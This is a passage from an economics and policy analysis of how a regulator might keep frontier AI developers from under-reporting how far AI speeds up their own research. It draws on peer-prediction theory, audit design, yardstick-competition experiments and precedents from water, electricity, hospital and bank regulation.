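Risk aversion is another problem. At a 55% chance of a match, even an honest developer has a 45% chance of losing 66. The bet is fair on average, but few companies would accept it without being paid to. A developer whose true factor is 1 might even report 2 to avoid the bet.

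The regulator also has to know the chance of a match, and nobody has estimated it for AI developers. If the regulator designs the bet for 80% but the true chance is 60%, a developer that honestly reports 1 loses 4 on average. A developer whose true factor is 2 loses only 8 on the bet by reporting 1, so lying leaves it 2 better off.

The bet also rewards the developers for telling the same lie. If both always report 1, each wins 4 every time, on top of whatever it gains from reporting low.

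### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed peer prediction for settings such as online reviews, where nobody may ever learn a product's true quality. The organiser turns each person's report into a forecast of what another person will report, and pays according to how accurate the forecast is.

In the two-developer example, the regulator would treat a report of 2 as a forecast that the other developer has an 80% chance of reporting 2. It could award 100 points, minus 100 times the square of the forecast's error. If the other developer does report 2, the error is 0.2 and the score is 96. If not, the error is 0.8 and the score is 36. When the other developer is honest, an honest developer scores 84 on average and a liar scores 48. The regulator then only has to make the points valuable enough to outweigh the gain from lying.

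However, if both developers always report 1, both score 96, which is more than they would score by reporting honestly. A developer that honestly reported 2 while the other reported 1 would score 36. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because neither developer's report depends on what it knows and neither gains by changing strategy alone. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) notes that every peer-prediction method has such equilibria. In experiments, some groups reported truthfully, but another settled on an uninformative equilibrium.

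Later designers tried to make honesty the most profitable equilibrium, for example by paying less for agreement that was likely anyway. Gao and colleagues argue that these designs overlook signals that take little effort to observe. Students who grade one another's essays are supposed to agree because they have all judged the quality, but they can also agree by giving high marks to long essays with few spelling mistakes. A method can't distinguish these two kinds of agreement if it uses only the grades and has no prior information about how grades based on quality should be distributed. Gao and colleagues prove that no such method can guarantee that honest grading earns the most. When careful grading takes effort, there are always some situations in which every student would be better off if they all used the easier signal.

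AI developers also have a signal they can get with little effort. Since METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, any developer could report a factor of 2 without measuring anything. If they all did, their reports would agree perfectly.

Gao and colleagues recommend occasional checks against the truth. For example, in a class where students grade essays, a teaching assistant also grades a random sample. A student who graded one of those essays earns more if their grade matches the assistant's, and receives a fixed reward for grading any other essay. A student's reward then doesn't depend on the other students, so careful grading can be the best choice whatever they do.

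Adding peer prediction to the checks can weaken a developer's incentive to measure carefully. Suppose careful measurement costs a developer 2, and a careful report earns 10 more than a copied one when the regulator checks it. A 20% chance of a check is then enough to make careful measurement worthwhile. Now suppose the regulator also pays 5 for matching another developer's report when there is no check. If all the others copy METR's published figure, a copier always matches, while a careful developer might match half the time. The careful developer then expects 2.5 less in matching payments in each unchecked round, and the chance of a check must rise to 36% to make up for this.

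Gao and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Checks alone give a stronger guarantee of honesty than checks combined with peer prediction, and never need to be more frequent. This holds under conditions that all the broadly usable peer-prediction methods they knew of satisfy.

The proof assumes that the chance of a check is fixed in advance. The paper suggests that varying it with the reports might help to break up uninformative equilibria. Varying it with the results of earlier checks looks even more promising. In the worked example, the regulator needed a random audit rate above 50% to stop all five developers from reporting 1.0. If the regulator instead audits each developer independently with a 13% chance, and audits all five as soon as it catches one lying, then when all five lie, each has about a 50% chance of being caught (1 − 0.87⁵), and the expected fine slightly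 exceeds the gain of 10. When all five are honest, the regulator carries out fewer than one audit per round on average. This rule uses the similarity between developers in a different way, by treating one developer's false report as a reason to audit the others.

### What could an audit establish?

All these calculations assume that an audit reveals the true factor. METR's assessment of Anthropic, the closest thing to an audit so far, left a wide range of plausible answers, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

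Imprecise audits can stop developers from reporting honestly in the worked example. Suppose an audit's estimate has a margin of error of 0.8 either way, roughly like METR's. To avoid fining honest developers, the regulator imposes the fine only if the estimate exceeds the report by more than 0.8. A developer that lowers its report by 0.1 then has about a 4% chance of a fine if the regulator audits it. With a 10% chance of an audit, the expected fine falls from 2 to about 0.08, while the developer gains 1 from the lower report. Every developer would lower its report by 0.1, the average would fall by 0.1, and they could all keep lowering their reports in this way until the reports reached 1.0.

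Disagreement among staff also makes under-reporting hard to prove, because under-reporting means reporting less than the developer believes to be true. Suppose five research leads at one company put its factor at 1.4, 1.7, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.8. If the company reports 1.4, it can point to a well-informed employee who sincerely believes that number. An auditor might strongly suspect that the company picked the lowest estimate on purpose, but would struggle to prove that the report was false.

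An auditor can much more firmly establish facts about how the company produced the report, such as when each model became available to staff, how it scored, and whether the company left out any results. The auditor can also check whether the company has changed its method since the last report and whether its internal documents contain a different estimate. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private wording because it had read both versions of the company's risk report.

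The regulator could therefore require a procedure and fine developers for breaking it. For example, each developer might have to collect separate written estimates from the people in certain senior research posts, before any of them sees a draft of the report, and then publish the median and the range. The company above would have to report 2.0, with a range of 1.4 to 2.8. An auditor could read the estimates and interview the people who gave them. If the company had reported 1.4 as its median, an audit would almost certainly expose it, so the fines in the worked example would again deter that kind of misreporting.

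A company could still influence the answers, perhaps by letting staff know which number it prefers. The regulator could make this harder by choosing the posts itself and interviewing staff without their managers present.

The staff might also be sincerely wrong. In METR's early trial, developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. An audit of the procedure would have confirmed that they believed this, but METR had to time their work to find out whether it was true.

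## Could a handful of developers settle on similar reports?

Developers would file automation reports repeatedly, perhaps every six months, and each could see what the others had reported. Over time they might learn that they all face lighter duties when they all report low figures. They could coordinate tacitly, without meeting or agreeing on anything. In tacit coordination, each firm keeps acting in a way that benefits them all because it expects the others to respond if it stops. In laboratory experiments, players under yardstick competition have often coordinated, even under the leave-one-out yardstick, which in theory gives the best incentives.

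### The price of breaking ranks

Potters and colleagues quantify the incentive to stop cooperating in a market with two firms, each serving its own area. A firm's payoff in each round is its profit plus the benefit of slack, which is the easier life its managers have when they don't keep costs down. This benefit is greatest at a unit cost of 20, so the firms' combined payoff is highest when both choose that cost and charge a price of 20.

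| What happens in a round | Payoff under leave-one-out | Payoff under the uniform yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm coordinates | 144 | 353 |
| Both coordinate | 400 | 400 |
| One firm breaks ranks (its own payoff) | 544 | 441 |

Under leave-one-out, a firm that breaks ranks cuts its cost to 8 and still charges 20, because its price depends only on the other firm's cost. It gains 144 points in that round (544 − 400). But suppose the other firm then gives up on coordination for good. From the next round on, the firm that broke ranks earns 144 instead of 400, a loss of 256 in every round. (It is a coincidence that 144 appears twice.)

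Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on how much the firm cares about later rounds. If it discounts them at a rate *d* per round, losing 256 in every later round is like losing 256/*d* today. At 10% a round, that comes to 2,560 points, which is far more than 144. Breaking ranks pays only if *d* is above 256/144, or 1.78. In general, coordination can last if

*d* ≤ (payoff from coordinating − payoff without coordination) / (payoff from breaking ranks − payoff from coordinating)

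Under the uniform yardstick, a firm gains only 41 by abandoning coordination and then loses 47 in each later round, so the highest rate at which firms can sustain coordination is about 1.14.

Both limits are very high. A firm with a discount rate of 178% values a point in the next round at 36% of a point now, and few firms are that impatient. But Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, point out that discounting can also represent doubt about whether the arrangement will continue. If two firms care equally about the present and the future but give the scheme a 40% chance of surviving to the next round, they could still coordinate under leave-one-out, whereas under the uniform yardstick they would need a chance of about 47%.

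So leave-one-out, the scheme with the stronger incentives, is easier to undermine through coordination, at least in this example. Firms that compete under it earn so little that they have much more to lose when coordination breaks down. It also makes defecting more tempting, which makes coordination harder to sustain. Potters and colleagues can show that the first effect always outweighs the second, but only in a version of their model where customer demand and the marginal benefit of slack are both linear.

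### What players did in the laboratory

This arithmetic shows only that coordination *can* last. Competing in every round is just as stable, so Potters and colleagues tested which outcome people would reach. They had 29 pairs of students in Tilburg play 50 rounds with no way to talk to each other.

On average, pairs coordinated perfectly in 27.3 of the 50 rounds under leave-one-out, but in only 11.3 under the uniform yardstick. More than 60% of the pairs under the uniform yardstick never coordinated perfectly, compared with 19% under leave-one-out. If everyone had competed, leave-one-out would have produced all of the possible gain to society, and the uniform yardstick 91% of it. In the experiment, the uniform yardstick produced 88% and leave-one-out produced 76%, barely more than the 73% that perfect coordination in every round would have produced.

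The students adjusted their costs step by step, rather than punishing each other for ever as the arithmetic assumes. The player with the lower cost tended to raise it in the next round, and the player with the higher cost tended to lower it. These responses were stronger under leave-one-out, where the lower-cost player raised its cost by 2.7 on average, compared with 1.3 under the uniform yardstick.

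Potters and colleagues suggest that players could understand each other's intentions more easily under the leave-one-out yardstick. A firm's high cost then raises only the other firm's price, so it looks like an offer to cooperate. Under the uniform yardstick, a high cost also raises the firm's own price, so the other player can't tell whether the move is friendly or selfish.

The players took time to coordinate. Average costs under leave-one-out rose from about 13 at the start to 18.4 by round 40. They fell in the last few rounds, when the players had little left to gain from coordinating.

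Dijkstra and colleagues made coordination easier by giving players a chat window before every round, where they could make explicit agreements that real firms generally can't make legally. The game lasted at least 20 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The researchers first compared four yardsticks in markets with two firms, one twice as large as the other. The price under full coordination was 12 in every case.

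| Yardstick | Price predicted without coordination | Rounds with full coordination | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, weighted by firm size | 6.67 | 43% | 10.76 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 56% | 9.80 |
| Uniform, unweighted | 6.00 | 71% | 10.99 |
| Best-practice | 12.00 | 92% | 11.65 |

The best-practice yardstick did worst, which is unsurprising because it gives no firm a reason to cut its costs first. The unweighted average also did badly, but a regulator might well choose it for acceleration factors, because there is no obvious reason to give one developer's factor more weight than another's.

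The gap between 43% and 56% could easily be due to chance. Dijkstra and colleagues ran a larger comparison of the weighted uniform yardstick and leave-one-out, varying the number of firms and their sizes. The table shows how often the players coordinated fully.

| Firms and their market shares | Uniform, weighted | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal firms | 56% | 74% |
| Two firms: 2/3 and 1/3 | 43% | 56% |
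| Three equal firms | 72% | 63% |
| Three firms: 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 | 58% | 26% |
| Three firms: 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 | 34% | 44% |
| All groups | 53% | 53% |

With two equal firms, as in Tilburg, players coordinated more under leave-one-out, but the difference was not statistically significant. With three firms this pattern disappeared, and the only significant difference in the table (58% against 26%) shows less coordination under leave-one-out. Leave-one-out also produced somewhat lower prices across all groups, 9.71 against 10.32, because prices fell further when full coordination failed. So a regulator needn't reject leave-one-out for fear of coordination, but shouldn't expect it to prevent coordination.

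Inequality between firms affected coordination more than the choice between these two yardsticks. Equal firms coordinated fully in about two-thirds of rounds, compared with fewer than half for unequal firms. Adding a third firm reduced coordination from 64% to 44% under the leave-one-out yardstick, but under the uniform yardstick three firms coordinated slightly more often than two.

The chat window probably explains much of the three-firm result. Dijkstra and colleagues allowed communication partly because groups of more than two players find it hard to coordinate without it. Neither experiment tested four or five players who couldn't talk, which would be the closest match to AI developers that obey competition law.

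### When breaking ranks doesn't pay even once

In these experiments, players had an incentive to stop coordinating, because a player who did so earned more in that round. A relative audit rule may not create that incentive. In the earlier audit example, a developer that reported honestly while the others all reported 1.0 gave up an expected gain of 8 and got nothing in return.

*Tax compliance as a coordination game* (Alm and McKee, 2004) studies taxpayers who are chosen for audit by comparing their declarations with one another's. Each taxpayer plays against the others as well as the tax authority, and evading is safer when the others evade too. Frontier developers may find it easier to coordinate than taxpayers, who are numerous and can't see one another's declarations. There are only a few developers, and they publish at least some of their figures.

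Chong and Huet show that it matters a lot whether the regulator fines dishonest firms or rewards honest ones. In their model, two firms always face the same conditions, good or bad, and both profit if they claim good conditions are bad. If the two reports differ, the regulator knows the firm claiming bad conditions has lied. It can fine that firm, reward the other, or do both.

If the regulator only imposes fines, the firms can coordinate on false reports indefinitely, however impatient they are. A firm that tells the truth gets its rival fined, but gains nothing itself and loses its share of the profits from later lies.

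A reward can break this up, but it has to be large. Let *G* be what each firm gains per round from the shared lie, and *δ* the value it places on a point in the next round, as a fraction of a point now. The reward must be greater than

*G* / (1 − *δ*)

If *G* is 8, the reward has to exceed 80 when *δ* is 0.9 and 160 when *δ* is 0.95. Chong and Huet doubt that a regulator could credibly promise sums this large, since patient firms most need tempting.

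The reward also has an upper limit, because a firm offered too much will claim good conditions when they are bad. In Chong and Huet's model this limit is fairly high, because a firm that claims good conditions must then meet a demanding cost target. A developer that falsely reports a factor of 2 has no such target to meet. The regulator would therefore have to check the higher report before paying for it, and might not be able to tell from an audit as imprecise as today's whether the developer had earned the money.

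### Does similarity help the regulator or the firms?

The more closely developers' true factors move together, the more their reports reveal about one another. But firms in nearly identical circumstances may also find it easier to coordinate, and economists disagree about which effect is larger. Tangerås (2002), in *Collusion-proof yardstick competition*, finds that the benefit of yardstick competition vanishes as the correlation between firms approaches perfect. Laffont and Martimort (1998), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, find that near-perfect correlation almost eliminates the cost of collusion, so the regulator does nearly as well as if it knew everything.

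Laffont and Martimort's example is a public project, such as a bridge for two towns. Each town would like to pay less by claiming to value the bridge little. When the towns start to collude, each already knows its own valuation but can't prove it to the other. They have to agree on a joint lie while each has a reason to mislead the other as well as the government.

The government can exploit this mistrust by cancelling the bridge whenever the two reports differ. When the towns' valuations are very highly correlated, this threat is enough to break their agreement, yet the government rarely has to carry it out. If honest reports would differ only 1% of the time, it cancels only 1% of bridges.

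The result reverses if the towns can show each other proof of their valuations. The government then has no mistrust to exploit, and collusion becomes harder to stop as the towns become more alike. Its best plan is to build the same bridge whether one town or both report a low valuation, so it makes much less use of what the towns tell it.

Tangerås assumes that firms make their agreement before either learns anything private, and that they can't communicate afterwards. Chong and Huet identify this timing as the main difference between the two analyses. Firms that sign early have no secrets from each other yet, so the regulator can't use those secrets against them.

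Tangerås's timing seems to fit AI developers better. Tacit coordination would be a standing habit, such as a shared way of calculating the acceleration factor, adopted before the developers run the latest numbers. Laffont and Martimort's hopeful result also requires that developers cannot verify one another's figures, but they can to some extent. Researchers move between companies and have friends at rival ones, so a developer may have a fair idea of whether a rival's published factor matches what the rival's staff believe.

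Tangerås also has a more reassuring result, that collusion harms society only if firms can commit to paying one another. Developers couldn't ask a court to enforce such payments. But a developer that sells computing power to a rival could hide a payment in the price, and firms that deal with each other repeatedly can return favours later. Laffont and Martimort treat enforceable payments in their model partly as a stand-in for such repeated dealing.

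If Tangerås's result carries over to automation reports, comparison would be most useful at an intermediate correlation, high enough to make the reports informative but not so high that developers could eliminate the benefit by coordinating.

### What would help or hinder AI developers

Nothing published so far suggests that developers coordinate their reports, but it would be easy for them to start. There are few developers, and any departure from a common line would quickly show in their public statements.

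Developers would also have an obvious number to aim for if a regulator adopted Anthropic's safety threshold, a factor of 2, as its trigger. Each would know without discussion that the convenient answer was a little below 2. They wouldn't have to choose the same figure, since 1.7 and 1.9 would have the same consequences.

Developers could also report similar figures without lying. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. Developers could all adopt assumptions from the lower part of that range and publicly defend them as a cautious common standard. I think this is the most likely form of coordination, because a shared method can carry over from one report to the next without being renegotiated each time circumstances change, as a shared number would have to be. Developers could also agree on the method openly, in a standards body that had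 good reasons to want comparable figures.

The experiments suggest that AI developers' unequal positions would make coordination harder. But inequality may matter less here than in the laboratory, where coordination succeeded only if everybody chose a high cost. Suppose one developer's true factor is 1.3 and three others have factors near 2.5. The slow developer has no duties to avoid and can report 1.3 honestly. Its report still helps the others, because it lowers the average that the regulator compares them with.

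However, a slow developer might not want to report 1.3, because a higher figure could impress investors and recruits. That temptation is probably the strongest force against coordinated under-reporting. Investors may in effect already offer the reward that Chong and Huet think regulators can't afford. By their formula, a developer that gains 8 a round from coordination and values the next round at 90% of the present one would stop coordinating for a one-off benefit worth more than 80. A stock market listing might well be worth that much. But investors reward high figures whether or not they are true, so the developers might end up overstating their acceleration instead.

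Chong and Huet also study a version of their model in which the regulator periodically auctions the right to serve both areas, then regulates the winners for several rounds. A firm that stops cooperating with its rival at the auction can win both areas. The regulator then has no other firm to compare it with, so the firm can mislead the regulator about both areas until the next auction. If five rounds of regulation follow each auction, their formula implies that firms can't keep sharing the areas when they value the next round at roughly 52% to 83% as much as the current one, though more patient firms still can. A large government contract that came up every few years might similarly tempt AI developers to stop cooperating, but it would have the least effect on the most patient developers.

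Another problem with relying on developers' wish to boast is that they can boast about one figure and be modest about another. OpenAI advertises agent-workdays and Anthropic advertises merged code, but neither figure triggers any safety duty. The acceleration factor does, and Anthropic's public wording on it was much vaguer, perhaps for innocent reasons. A developer that wanted to satisfy both its investors and its regulator could report impressive activity and modest acceleration, and so could all its rivals.

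The regulator could narrow this gap by requiring each developer to report the same acceleration factor to investors and officials. Choosing a figure to please one audience would then hurt the developer with the other.

### Telling coordination from a common shock

Honest developers would file similar reports if the same events moved all their true factors. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that each developer's true factor has a standard deviation of 0.5. Five honest reports will typically have a standard deviation around their own average of about 0.32 if the correlation between developers is 0.6, and about 0.16 if it is 0.9.

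Suppose a regulator receives five reports with a standard deviation of 0.16. Honest developers would file reports at least that close together about 9% of the time if the correlation were 0.6, but about 59% of the time if it were 0.9. Since nobody has estimated the correlation, the regulator can't tell whether these reports are suspicious or ordinary.

Bunching just below a threshold is more informative. Suppose all five reports fall between 1.8 and 2.0, and extra duties start at 2. Even if the developers' true factors were centred on 1.9, honest reports would all land in that range in only about one round in 1,000 at a correlation of 0.6, and about one in 40 at 0.9. Random error in the reports would make this even rarer. Several rounds of such bunching would be hard to explain by shared shocks, although the regulator would have to rule out developers copying a published estimate such as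 METR's.

Bunching still wouldn't prove coordination, because each developer has its own reason to stay below 2 and might shade its report in the same way even if it knew nothing about the others. The cause affects which remedies would work. More frequent random audits would discourage both kinds of shading, but hiding developers' reports from one another would disrupt only coordination. Competition authorities would also care whether the developers had coordinated.

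Three tests could help a regulator separate these explanations.

| Test | If developers share a shock | If each shades on its own | If they coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the reports with an external anchor | Reports and anchor move together | Reports stay below the anchor | Reports stay below the anchor |
| Move the trigger for extra duties from 2 to 2.5 | Reports stay the same | Reports rise | Reports rise |
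| Stop showing developers one another's reports | Reports stay as close as before | Reports stay as close as before | Reports probably drift apart |

The anchor test depends on a real slowdown being visible outside the reports. If a chip shortage had slowed every developer, their new models would also have improved more slowly on public benchmarks. But an anchor as imprecise as METR's assessment wouldn't reveal a shared understatement of 0.5. The test also can't distinguish deliberate misreporting from an honest mistake that every developer makes, such as using the same saturated benchmark.

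Moving the trigger helps the regulator tell shading from honest mistakes, because neither a chip shortage nor a saturated benchmark depends on where the trigger is set. If reports that had sat at 1.9 for two years rose to 2.4 in the first round after the change, the regulator could be fairly sure that the developers had been shading their reports. It would have to make the change at short notice, since developers with more room under the trigger might actually speed up if they had time. A drawback of the test is that developers with true factors between 2 and 2.5 would escape the extra duties while it lasted.

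Only the third test separates coordination from independent shading. Firms that coordinate would struggle to notice when one of them deviates, or to find a new common figure when circumstances change, if they couldn't see one another's reports. If hiding the reports doubled their standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.32, a standard statistical comparison of four rounds with visible reports and four with hidden reports would detect the change more than 80% of the time. With half-yearly reports, that would take four years. Developers could also defeat the test by announcing their figures to investors, or by keeping to a shared method that doesn't require them to watch one another.

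A regulator might also look for the pattern Potters and colleagues saw in their students, who moved towards each other's last choice. A developer whose reports kept moving towards its rivals' previous reports would look suspicious. But techniques also take time to spread between developers, so honest reports from OpenAI and Anthropic could show one following the other too.

Coordination fell suddenly at the end of the Tilburg experiment, so another possible test is to announce that a certain round will be the last to carry consequences for later rounds. This would work only if a developer could gain within a single round by reporting differently from the others, for example because investors rewarded high figures. Under a relative audit rule alone, a developer would have no more reason to do so in the last round than in any other.

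Internal documents may reveal more than any of these patterns. If an auditor found that research leads at four companies privately estimated factors from 1.4 to 2.8, while all four companies published figures just below 2, a shared shock could not explain the difference. Drafts might show whether a company lowered its figure to avoid duties or to stay in line with its rivals. Companies that coordinate tacitly don't send each other messages about it, but the staff preparing a company's report may still write to one another about what they expect rivals to report.

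## What happened when regulators compared firms in other industries?

Regulators have compared water companies, electricity networks, hospitals and banks for decades. Their experience provides evidence on questions that student experiments can't answer, such as what a regulator loses when one firm buys another and how firms classify their own work. Banking is the closest parallel to automation reports, because many banks use their own models to calculate the risk figures their regulators rely on.

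### Water: the value of one more company

In England and Wales, the water regulator Ofwat sets five-year spending allowances for 16 regional monopolies. Companies that disagree can appeal to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA's *Water PR24 References Final Determinations* (2026) puts the allowances for 2025 to 2030 at £104 billion. Ofwat (2022) says comparisons determine more than 80% of costs, which account for about 70% of the prices customers pay.

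Ofwat's *Econometric base cost models for PR24* (2023) describes statistical models that predict what each company should spend, given features such as its size, the population density of its area and how much treatment its water needs. Ofwat then chooses an efficient company as the benchmark and expects the others to catch up. If the models predict £100 million for one company, and the benchmark company spends 5% less than predicted, the first company's allowance is about £95 million. Ofwat has used the median company, the upper quartile and the fourth most efficient company as its benchmark at different times.

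Ofwat acknowledges that its predictions have wide confidence intervals, largely because there are few companies. It therefore listens to companies that say their circumstances are special, which Shleifer's regulator must refuse to do. Disputes are still common. Five of the 16 companies took their latest settlements to the CMA, asking for £2.7 billion on top of the £26.6 billion Ofwat had allowed them.

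Ofwat needs companies to compare, so the authorities review water mergers for the damage they would do to its comparisons. In 2007 the Competition Commission, the CMA's predecessor, put a monetary value on the loss of one company after South East Water and Mid Kent Water merged, reducing the number of companies from 22 to 21. *A liquid market for mergers?* (Horncastle and Kumbhakar, 2007) reports that the Commission first compared the theoretical precision of a model using 22 companies with that of a model using 21, then converted the difference into money. Horncastle and Kumbhakar, whose firm advised the merging companies' owners, objected that a merger also creates a new company to compare. When they re-ran the models with the merged company included, the industry's estimated inefficiency changed by only about 0.2%.

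The Commission concluded that the harm was real but small. The Competition Commission's *Notice of acceptance of Final Undertakings* required the companies to make a one-off cut totalling £4 million to their customers' bills and to pass on £3.1 million a year of merger savings at the next price review. The two companies served about two million people, so the one-off cut came to roughly £2 per person. Customers elsewhere received nothing, although a less precise benchmark can affect their bills too.

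In 2024 the CMA reviewed the purchase of SES Water by Pennon, which already owned South West Water. The merger would have left Ofwat with 16 companies to compare instead of 17. In *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024), the CMA estimates the general loss of precision in Ofwat's comparisons at between 0 and 5%, and expects each further merger to do more damage as fewer companies remain.

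When Ofwat re-ran its models with the two companies combined, more than half of the predictions became less precise. The rest became more precise because SES was unusually inefficient, and merging it into a larger company removed an outlier. The CMA warned that losing an outlier this way could make a model look more reliable than it is. If two similar companies have very different costs, one may be badly run or the model may be missing something important, and a regulator would want to know which.

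Pennon's consultants also found that the merger would make the benchmark stricter, and so save customers money. Ofwat attributed most of this effect to the way the upper quartile is calculated. With 17 companies, the upper quartile is exactly the fifth most efficient company, but with 16 it falls between the fourth and the fifth, so the benchmark becomes stricter even if no company has improved.

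All these effects would be larger for AI developers. The margin of error of a simple average widens by about 3% when 17 firms become 16, but by about 15% when four become three. A standard based on the upper quartile could also tighten when the least accurate developer leaves the market. Suppose a regulator set the standard at the upper quartile for accuracy among five developers with measurement errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The maximum allowed error would be 0.2, but it would fall to 0.175 if the developer with the 0.6 error left.

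The CMA let Pennon keep SES on condition that it continued to report separate cost and performance data, which the CMA expected to preserve most of the comparison. This remedy would work less well if one AI developer bought another. Two water networks remain physically separate under one owner, but merged developers would probably soon share models and researchers, so their two reports would describe much the same research.

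Ofwat also has an advantage no AI regulator has, because its models use what companies have actually spent. But in its 2024 review it also judged companies on their business plans, and provisionally reduced the allowed returns of those whose plans it considered incomplete or not ambitious enough. The CMA's *Water PR24 References Final Determinations Volume 6* (2026) notes that the government will abolish this assessment, so that companies have no incentive to bid for less investment than they need. Developers would have the same kind of incentive to understate their acceleration factors if a regulator rewarded low ones.

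Ofwat's comparison after a thaw in early 2018 is a better precedent for AI. The thaw left more than 200,000 customers without water for over four hours. Ofwat found that some companies had prepared well and others badly, and it required four of them to submit externally audited action plans. The weather had affected the whole country, so it was a weak excuse for a company that did much worse than its neighbours, and Ofwat could decide which companies should explain themselves without a precise model.

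The UK government now intends to replace Ofwat with a regulator that relies more on teams who know individual companies well. Its reasons go far beyond benchmarking and include pollution and some companies' weak finances. Dedicated teams would be even more practical for AI, because a government would need only four or five.

### Electricity: giving peers part of the weight

Norway's energy regulator compares local electricity networks, of which there were more than 100 when the present scheme began in 2007. It calculates a cost norm for each network by finding the combination of other networks that delivers a similar service most cheaply. At first, half of a network's allowed revenue was based on this norm and half on its own costs. The regulator raised the norm's share to 60% in 2009 and later to 70%.

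Suppose a network spends 100 and its norm is 80. If the norm counts for 60% and the network's own costs for 40%, the network may collect 88 (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 80). If it cuts its costs by 1, its revenue falls by 0.4, so it keeps 60% of the saving. This incentive is weaker than the one in Shleifer's scheme, but the blend also limits the damage when the norm is wrong.

The norm can easily be wrong, because a network that runs through snowy forest or out to small islands costs more to maintain. The regulator corrects for geography statistically, and companies dispute how well it does so. In the Netherlands the dispute was over the regulator's legal powers. An appeals tribunal ruled in 2002 that the regulator could not set a different efficiency target for each company, and its first round of targets collapsed.

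An AI regulator could borrow the idea of partial weight, for example by basing its expectation of a developer's report partly on peers and partly on public benchmarks. It should not copy the way Norway's regulator scales the norms so that a network of average efficiency earns a normal return. With that scaling, if every network's costs rise by 10%, the norms eventually rise too. That is reasonable for electricity, but an AI regulator that did the same would adjust its expectations to match a speed-up shared by all developers, and so would miss it.

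### Hospitals: who chooses the category?

Shleifer's main example was Medicare, the US health programme for older people. In October 1983 it began paying hospitals a fixed amount per admission. The amount depended on the patient's diagnosis group and, after a transition period, on average costs across the country. There were thousands of hospitals, so no single one could noticeably shift the average.

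Hospitals responded quickly. Katherine Kahn and colleagues (1990), at the research institute RAND, compared 14,012 patients treated for one of five serious conditions before or after the change. Stays became 24% shorter. Deaths within 30 days, adjusted for how sick patients were on arrival, fell from 16.5% to 15.4%, though medicine was improving anyway. But Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues, working on the same project, found that the share of patients sent home who were unstable when they left rose from 10% to 15%.

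The fixed payments also gave hospitals a reason to record diagnoses that paid more. Leemore Dafny (2005) studied a 1988 reform that sharply changed the prices of many diagnosis groups. Hospitals responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most, and for-profit hospitals did this more than others. Dafny found no sign that hospitals treated those patients more intensively.

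Hospitals could do this because they wrote the diagnoses themselves, and AI developers would have similar discretion. Anthropic's threshold counts a doubling of progress only if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. A developer wanting to stay below it could report its pace accurately but attribute most of the speed-up to extra chips or better data. A regulator that adjusted its comparison for the causes of acceleration would therefore have to check those causes as carefully as the size of the speed-up. Medicare could at least check a diagnosis against the patient's records, but Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed to its speed-up.

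### Banks: reporting your own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers don't repay. Riskier loans require more capital. Under Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, banks can estimate the risk using their own models if their supervisors approve. The most important estimate is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a year.

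In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) show how a lower estimate of a loan's default probability reduces a bank's capital requirement. A typical corporate loan counts toward the requirement at about 90% of its value if the estimate is 1.5%, and at about 75% if it is 0.8%. If a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the counted amount, the lower estimate reduces the capital behind a $100 million loan from about $7.2 million to about $6 million. Banks prefer to hold less capital because the same profit is then a higher return on shareholders' money. Supervisors review the banks' models, but the rules Plosser and Santos studied set no specific penalty for a model that performed badly.

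A developer whose duties depended on its acceleration factor would have much the same reason to shade it.

### Different estimates for the same loan

Banks often share large loans, so Plosser and Santos could compare different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower at the same time. The loans' true risk therefore couldn't explain any difference between the estimates. US supervisors had collected the data, which covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013.

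The banks disagreed systematically. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an estimated default probability about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the median estimate of 0.7%.

Weak banks might just have been more optimistic, so Plosser and Santos looked for evidence that would separate optimism from shading:

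- When they compared each bank with itself over time, its estimates still fell relative to its peers' as its capital ratio fell. A permanent difference in attitude couldn't explain this.
- The link between low capital and low estimates was stronger for large and risky loans, where shading saves more capital. It was weaker for borrowers listed on a stock exchange, about whom outsiders know more.
- Weak banks' estimates did a poorer job of explaining the interest rates they charged. This suggests that the banks were using information in their pricing that they had left out of their reports.

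None of this proves that a particular bank lied, and the comparison shows only how low a bank's estimates were relative to other banks', not whether they were wrong. German evidence cited by Plosser and Santos helps to fill that gap. Behn and colleagues studied companies that had several loans from the same bank. The banks reported lower default probabilities for the loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' own models, yet those loans defaulted more often. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the later journal version of the US study, also interprets its results as under-reporting.

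The study is encouraging for a regulator that oversees few firms. On average, only 2.4 banks reported on each loan, but the pattern became clear because there were thousands of loans. An AI regulator that gets one factor from each of four developers has four numbers. If it asked each developer for 50 smaller estimates of the same things, it would have 200.

Plosser and Santos could tell which banks had a motive to misreport because published accounts showed which ones were short of capital. This would be harder to do with AI developers. The developer with the strongest reason to understate its factor is probably the one whose true factor is just above a threshold, and the regulator doesn't know which developer that is.

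### The common test portfolio

Most bank assets are not shared loans, so supervisors also describe a set of investments or borrowers and have each bank run it through its own model. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published the results of a test in which 15 banks calculated the risk of the same hypothetical trading portfolio. The report also analysed the banks' public data (Basel Committee, 2013).

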